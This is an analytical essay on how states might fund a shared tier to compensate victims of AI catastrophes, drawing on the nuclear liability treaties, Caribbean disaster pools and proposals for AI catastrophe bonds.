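Insurers set premiums by risk, and states could set contributions the same way. Suppose states M and N host equal amounts of AI computing. M's developers have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that uses up a US$10 billion tier, and N's have a 1-in-4,000 chance. The expected cost is US$10 million a year for M and US$2.5 million for N. Contributions based on computing would be equal, but if each state paid its expected cost, M would pay four times as much as N. M would then save US$5 million a year if its developers halved their risk.

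Dividing contributions by risk is the only basis that rewards safety directly, but it depends on risk figures that nobody has. Insurers set car premiums from millions of past accidents, whereas there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. One insurer might put M's risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, which would make its premium US$10 million or US$1 million. A government facing the higher figure would object that it insulted its regulators. American nuclear suppliers have spent years contesting a much simpler ranking of risk.

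Members could keep the computing formula but have a technical panel multiply each state's share by between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on practices the panel can check, such as independent testing and the security of model weights. If M and N each owed US$1 billion and N had better practices, M might pay US$1.2 billion and N US$0.8 billion. But N would save the US$200 million only after a catastrophe. If the annual chance of one is 1 per cent, the expected saving is US$2 million a year, too little to change how a frontier developer behaves.

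Risk pricing is better done within each state than between states, because a national regulator can demand developers' safety records and a foreign government usually cannot. Members could divide the bill by computing power, which they can count, and each government could recover its share from its own developers according to their safety records. States without developers would have nobody to charge, but they would also owe little under a computing formula.

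### What inspectors would need to see

A formula based on chips needs a list of data centres and the number and type of chips in each, like the nuclear treaties' lists of reactors. Under the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party*, a successful objection to an entry takes effect from the day a member raised it. That works for reactors, which take years to build, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A state could declare its chips in January and double them by October. If an incident happened in November, an objection in December would come too late to change the state's share of the cost. An AI treaty would need quarterly declarations, and corrections backdated to the date of the incident.

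Inspectors would have to visit sites and compare their chip counts with customs records and chipmakers' sales. They would also have to decide when a chip starts to count, because delivered chips can take time to come online, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes. Governments will want to exclude military computers, as the Brussels convention excludes military reactors, but the same data centre can serve both military and civilian users.

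Other formulas would require more access. To check how much computing developers used for training, inspectors would need their logs of which chips ran and for how long. Setting premiums by risk would require the most access, including to safety test results and perhaps to unreleased models. Developers would worry about their trade secrets being exposed, and governments would worry about military secrets.

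Some members will refuse inspection. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures on Chinese AI computing as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque. If a treaty used lower bounds to set contributions, secrecy would reduce a state's bill. The treaty should therefore base the contribution of any member that refuses inspection on the highest credible outside estimate. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips in China range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so a government charged on the upper figure would have a good financial reason to admit inspectors.

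## Whether states would join, and whether the pool would hold

The formulas for dividing an AI tier assume that governments sign the treaty and pay when another member calls for the money. The argument that they should runs as follows:

- An AI catastrophe could do more damage than one government can pay for.
- Victims outside the developer's country need somebody to pay them.
- Each member gets cover worth more than its contribution.
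- States should therefore join.

The premises hold for many states, but they are weakest for the United States, which would have to provide most of the money.

### Damage too large for one treasury

A loss of US$10 billion is a fifth of a year's output for a country with a GDP of US$50 billion, but only about 0.03 per cent for the United States. A rich state can borrow the money and spread the cost over decades, as Japan is doing after Fukushima without help from a treaty.

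So the premise fits small and poor countries better than the countries where frontier developers are based. Damage could run to trillions of dollars and strain even the American budget, but a US$10 billion tier would then cover less than 1 per cent of the loss. A pool of that size is most useful when a moderately large loss falls on a country that cannot borrow cheaply.

### Somebody to pay the victims abroad

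After Chernobyl the Soviet Union paid foreign victims nothing, and governments such as Britain's and West Germany's compensated their own farmers. Farmers in a poorer country might have received nothing. A state that can afford to compensate its own victims does not strictly need a treaty, although its taxpayers bear a loss that someone else caused.

Most victims of an AI catastrophe would probably be foreign. If the damage from an American model were spread across countries in proportion to GDP, nearly three-quarters of it would fall outside the United States.

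That is a strong argument for having a payer, but not for making every state pay. A treaty could charge the responsible state for everything the developer cannot cover, which might be fairer, because that state supervises the developer and taxes its profits. But few legislatures would promise unlimited sums to foreigners, so sharing the bill is part of what it takes to get the responsible state to promise anything.

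### What each member gets for its money

Pooling redistributes losses without reducing them, so members cannot all receive more than they pay. The table uses the earlier example of a US$10 billion tier, which all states divide by the Brussels formula, and again assumes that damage follows GDP.

| US$ billion (rounded) | Pays | Its victims receive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.6 | –3.0 |
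| China | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| India | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| All other states | 3.0 | 5.4 | +2.4 |

Whether the United States loses by joining depends on what it would pay without a treaty. If it expected to compensate every foreign victim of an American developer, the same damage would cost it about US$7.4 billion, and joining would save it US$4.4 billion. If it expected to pay foreigners nothing, joining would cost it US$3 billion. Under present law, its situation is closer to the second case.

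Like a householder, a state may sensibly buy cover that costs more than it pays out on average, because one ruinous loss does more harm than many small payments. That is a good reason for a small country to join, but it matters much less to a government that could absorb the whole US$10 billion.

The United States would need a reason other than the money to join. In the nuclear case, that reason was largely the protection of American suppliers from lawsuits abroad. An AI treaty that limited what a developer owed and sent all claims to one court could be worth more than US$3 billion to American developers, and in return foreign victims could draw on a fund. Other states would benefit from this bargain only if the fund were large compared with the claims they gave up. They would do badly if they accepted a liability limit of US$1 billion and a US$10 billion tier, and a developer that could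 have paid US$50 billion then caused US$200 billion of damage.

### Tran's objections

Tran doubts that states could easily agree on a nuclear-style scheme for AI. They might dispute what counts as an incident and how much cover each level of severity should require. Tran also fears that compulsory minimums, such as €700 million of private insurance and €500 million of state money, would exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets.

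Only the €700 million comes from the Paris Convention. The other two tiers, including the €300 million that all members share, come from the Brussels convention and appear in the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party*, though Tran attributes all three to Paris. Greece, Portugal and Turkey belong to the Paris Convention but have not joined the shared tier, so a state can accept common liability rules and stay out of the pool.

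The minimums also bind only the state that has the installation. A country without a frontier developer would not have to provide the money, though a poor country that licensed its first developer would. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation had a concession for such states. Under the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, a state could guarantee SDR 150 million instead of SDR 300 million for up to ten years after the treaty opened for signature. In exchange, the part of the shared fund reserved for victims abroad would have risen from half to three-quarters. The ten years ran out in 2007, eight years before the treaty took effect, so no state used the concession. An AI treaty could avoid this by starting the period on the day it enters into force.

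Tran also objects that states with little AI would pay for those with a great deal. The nuclear treaties answer this fairly well. The 2026 amendment would exempt states without reactors, and the reserve gives victims abroad a prior claim on half the fund. But an exemption costs the other states little only under a formula like the 1997 one, which gives little weight to ability to pay. Under the Brussels formula, exempting every country without AI data centres would move a much larger sum onto the others. The cap meets the opposite complaint, from a state that would owe most of the bill, but at victims' expense.

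Tran's strongest objection is to using public money to cover private risk. During the coronavirus pandemic, international bodies ran no-fault compensation schemes for people injured by vaccines. Governments wanted the vaccines quickly, and whole populations benefited from them. Tran argues that private companies drive AI development for profit and that its products are not clearly a public good in the same sense. If states pay for the losses, companies keep the profits, and governments may compete to regulate them less. Tran finds public cover easier to justify where a government is deeply involved, for example when it deploys the system itself or develops it with a company.

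A government with developers can answer this objection by recovering its contribution from them. Where there are no developers to charge, the objection holds, and the exemption works better than any levy. Tran's exception also creates a problem for a shared tier, because when a government has deployed the system itself, its own taxpayers have a good reason to pay but other members' taxpayers have hardly any.

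The rivalry between the United States and China is a harder problem. Tran expects both to protect their lead in AI, distrust each other's figures and let some of the risk fall on other countries. The nuclear treaties offer little guidance, because their shared tiers have never included rival powers. The Brussels convention began among western European states, and an AI pool could likewise begin among allies. Without China, members would pay somewhat more, and the pool would not cover damage from a Chinese developer's model unless they agreed to pay for accidents that began outside it.

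Tran also suggests that a sudden crisis can open a narrow window for cooperation, since the disadvantages of acting separately become obvious. Nuclear history gives this limited support. Governments linked the Paris and Vienna conventions two years after Chernobyl, which required little of them, but did not adopt a worldwide shared tier until eleven years after the accident. States also have a reason to agree on the money before a disaster, because afterwards everyone knows which states would pay and which would receive.

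### Who has to sign first

A shared tier is of little use until enough large contributors have joined. Treaties therefore set a threshold for entry into force, which protects the first members from having to fund the pool alone but lets other states wait to join.

The newest example is a convention on ships that carry chemicals and liquefied gas, which governments adopted in 1996 and amended in 2010. Compensation comes first from the shipowner and then from a fund like the one for oil spills. According to Marine Link's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026), the convention could take effect only once it had twelve member states, four of them with large merchant fleets, and 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo a year. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified it in April 2026, and it will take effect in November 2027, thirty-one years after its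 adoption. Industry pays into this fund, so reluctance to spend public money cannot be the main reason for the delay.

An AI treaty could set its threshold as a share of the world's AI computing. Since the United States has about 72 per cent, any threshold above 28 per cent would let it block the treaty by staying out. A lower threshold would let the other states bring the treaty into force without it, but with a much smaller tier.

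States that would owe little may be deterred less by the amount than by the obligation itself. Only three African states belong to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, and the Ghana Embassy in Vienna's *Ghana signs amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* attributes this to worry about the cost, particularly in countries without reactors. Yet the two members without reactors stood to owe only about £4,000 between them. Finance ministries may dislike open-ended promises of any size, or the governments that stayed out may have had little reason to join.

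According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, four members, the minimum the treaty requires, asked for the conference that adopted the exemption, and eleven of the twelve members attended. Ghana supported the change even though it would still have to contribute. It is too early to tell whether the exemption will bring in new members. BILL's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026), an entry in a legislative tracker, records a European Commission proposal from July 2026 for Lithuania and Poland to take part in the treaty and its amendment. Poland has a research reactor and plans nuclear power stations, so it would contribute even with the exemption.

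### A member that stops being careful

A state that shares its losses has less reason to prevent them. Suppose that better supervision of developers costs a government US$5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe that uses up a US$10 billion tier from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. This saves US$10 million a year on average, so a state that had to pay the whole tier would fund the supervision. A member that pays 20 per cent of the tier saves only US$2 million and would not fund it if it considered only its own budget. The United States, paying 56 per cent, would save US$5.6 million, slightly more than the supervision costs.

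This overstates the problem, because a catastrophe would also harm the state's own people and use up the first tier, which the state guarantees alone. The smaller the shared tier is compared with the first, the less a careless government gains. A pool that paid from the first dollar would give governments much more reason to be careless.

The 1997 convention also discourages carelessness a little, because its cap does not protect the Installation State. That state's law may allow the public money to be recovered from an operator that was at fault, but other members have no such claim against a government that neglected its inspections.

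The pool could make safety rules a condition of admission. Under the 1997 convention, states with nuclear power plants can join only if they belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members report on their own safety and review each other's reports. This condition excludes few countries, because the safety treaty has no penalties and most states with reactors had joined it anyway. No equivalent AI treaty exists, so the pool's members would have to write the conditions themselves. They could start with independent testing before release, security for model weights and prompt reporting of incidents.

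Fixed rules would go out of date quickly. National regulators may understand a system only after developers have moved on to a more advanced one, according to a post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025). A treaty that needs every member's consent to change would be slower still. The members could instead let a technical panel revise the conditions each year by majority vote, though states with AI developers would probably demand a veto.

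Strict conditions also keep out the states whose developers are most dangerous, leaving those developers' victims with no claim on the pool. It would be better to admit a careless state and make it pay more. A member that failed an audit could lose its cap, or its government could have to wait longer for reimbursement of its own costs. Either penalty would fall on the government that neglected its duty, whereas cutting compensation would punish the victims.

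### When every member suffers at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that a loss in one place does not make a loss elsewhere more likely. Suppose ten states each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing 100. If they share every loss equally, each pays 10 when one state suffers a loss. Each still loses 1 a year on average, but it has exchanged a 1-in-100 chance of losing 100 for roughly a 1-in-10 chance of losing 10, which is much easier to budget for.

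If one fault strikes all ten states at once, total losses are 1,000. Each state pays 100 into the pool and takes 100 out, so the pool reduces no state's loss. The table also shows the case in between, and the effect of limiting the pool to 100 per incident, as the nuclear treaties limit theirs.

| States that each lose 100 | Final loss of an affected state, full sharing | Final loss of an unaffected state, full sharing | Final loss of an affected state, pool of 100 | Final loss of an unaffected state, pool of 100 |
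|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| All ten | 100 | – | 100 | – |

Limiting the pool protects members that escape the damage, but if five states suffer together, it reduces their losses by only a tenth.

Losses from a reactor accident cluster around one site, so most members of a large treaty would escape them. Losses from an AI incident could fall mainly on one state or on many at once. An attack on one country's electricity grid resembles a reactor accident, and a pool would help. A faulty update to a model that hospitals use in every member state is close to the last row of the table. A pathogen that criminals design with a model's help is also close to that row, because it would spread.

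Even when all members suffer, some will suffer more than others. If one state loses 100 and the other nine lose 10 each, full sharing leaves every state with a loss of 19. The worst-hit state's loss falls by 81, while each of the others' losses nearly doubles. This is closer to disaster aid than to insurance, and governments coping with their own losses may be slow to send it.

Some states already pay late in ordinary years. According to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary that a campaigning website reposted, the United States and China account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. Under the Brussels formula, the same two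 countries would owe 68 per cent of an AI tier. Disaster victims might attract more sympathy than an agency's budget, but compensating them would take far more money.

### Money set aside beforehand

Collecting money in advance removes the risk that members will not pay after a disaster. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, which governments in the region set up in 2007 with the World Bank's help, insures its members against hurricanes, earthquakes and heavy rain. Each government pays a yearly premium that depends on its risk and the cover it wants. The facility keeps reserves and buys reinsurance from companies outside the region. It bases payouts on measurements such as wind speed or ground movement, so it doesn't have to wait for a damage assessment, and it aims to pay within fourteen days.

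The payments are quick but small. After the 2010 earthquake Haiti received about US$8 million, roughly a thousandth of the damage. The facility also depends on conditions that don't hold for AI. A hurricane seldom strikes every member in the same year, insurers can set premiums from long weather records, and instrument readings determine when a payment is due.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which raise money directly from outside investors. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them yearly interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation.

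The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand five to seven times that in return, or 10 to 14 per cent, because nobody can estimate the risk well. If five developers each paid US$10 million a year, the US$50 million would pay for about US$350 million to US$500 million of cover. The commentary suggests the market could grow to US$3 billion to US$5 billion within years.

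States could issue such bonds together instead of creating a shared tier, or beneath one. At those rates, cover of US$10 billion would cost US$1 billion to US$1.4 billion a year, whether or not a catastrophe happened. A promise to pay after the event costs nothing until then and, with the same 2 per cent risk, averages US$200 million a year. For the higher price, states would have the money available on the day of the catastrophe even if every member had suffered, which a pool among the victims cannot offer.

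Under the proposal, the catastrophe that triggers payment could be defined as a court award, a measurable event or a total of AI losses across the industry. Waiting for a court is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment, but a disaster that happened some other way would trigger no payment. An industry-wide total suits a treaty best because members would not have to agree on which company or state was responsible, though somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. It would also give each developer less reason to be careful, so the proposal would use a safety index to set each developer's interest rate.

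The World Bank tried something similar with pandemic bonds in 2017. They paid poor countries about US$196 million, but only in spring 2020, after the coronavirus had spread around the world, because the conditions for payment took weeks to meet.

Another weakness of AI bonds is that an AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall at the same time as the bonds. Hurricanes hardly affect share prices, which is why investors like to hold hurricane bonds alongside shares. Buyers of AI bonds would want a higher return for the added risk, or would bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

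| Design | When members pay | If every member suffers at once | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tier on the nuclear model | After the incident | Members pay themselves | Members may pay late or not at all |
| Regional pool with premiums | Every year | Reserves and reinsurance still pay, up to a limit | Needs a record of losses to set premiums |
| Catastrophe bonds | Every year | Investors pay, up to a limit | Expensive, and pays only for the events defined |

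### What governments have proposed

No government appears to have proposed a shared tier for AI. Some official texts come near the subject.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts rules of international law, put liability for harm from lawful activities on its agenda in 1978 and finished in 2006, according to a UN-published introduction by its special rapporteur. The preamble to the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), an unofficial copy of the result, notes that incidents can happen even when a state has met its duty to prevent them. States would therefore not have to admit fault before arranging compensation.

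Under the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the operator of a hazardous activity should be liable without fault, and if its money runs out, the state where the harm began should make sure that more is available. Principle 7 encourages states to make separate agreements for particular kinds of hazardous activity, with funds from industry or states if the operator cannot pay. An AI pool would be an agreement of this kind. But the commission had physical harm in mind, so a poisoned water supply would fit the principles better than emptied bank accounts. The principles are also not binding, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them.

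The European Parliament dealt more directly with AI but was less willing to share costs. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, and asked the European Commission to propose liability rules for those who operate AI systems. The draft regulation attached to it would encourage member states to set up special compensation funds, for a limited time, when damage to many people far exceeded the liability limits. Such funds could also help victims of systems too new for regulators to have classified as high-risk, which might therefore be uninsured. The funds would be national, and the Parliament opposed filling gaps in insurance with a publicly funded compensation mechanism at EU level. It wanted to promote the EU's liability standards internationally, but a common standard would not commit any state to pay for another's accident.

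In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could give a pool the prompt notice it needs. That month six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press. Company heads also spoke to the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. None of these steps, as reported, would provide money to compensate victims.
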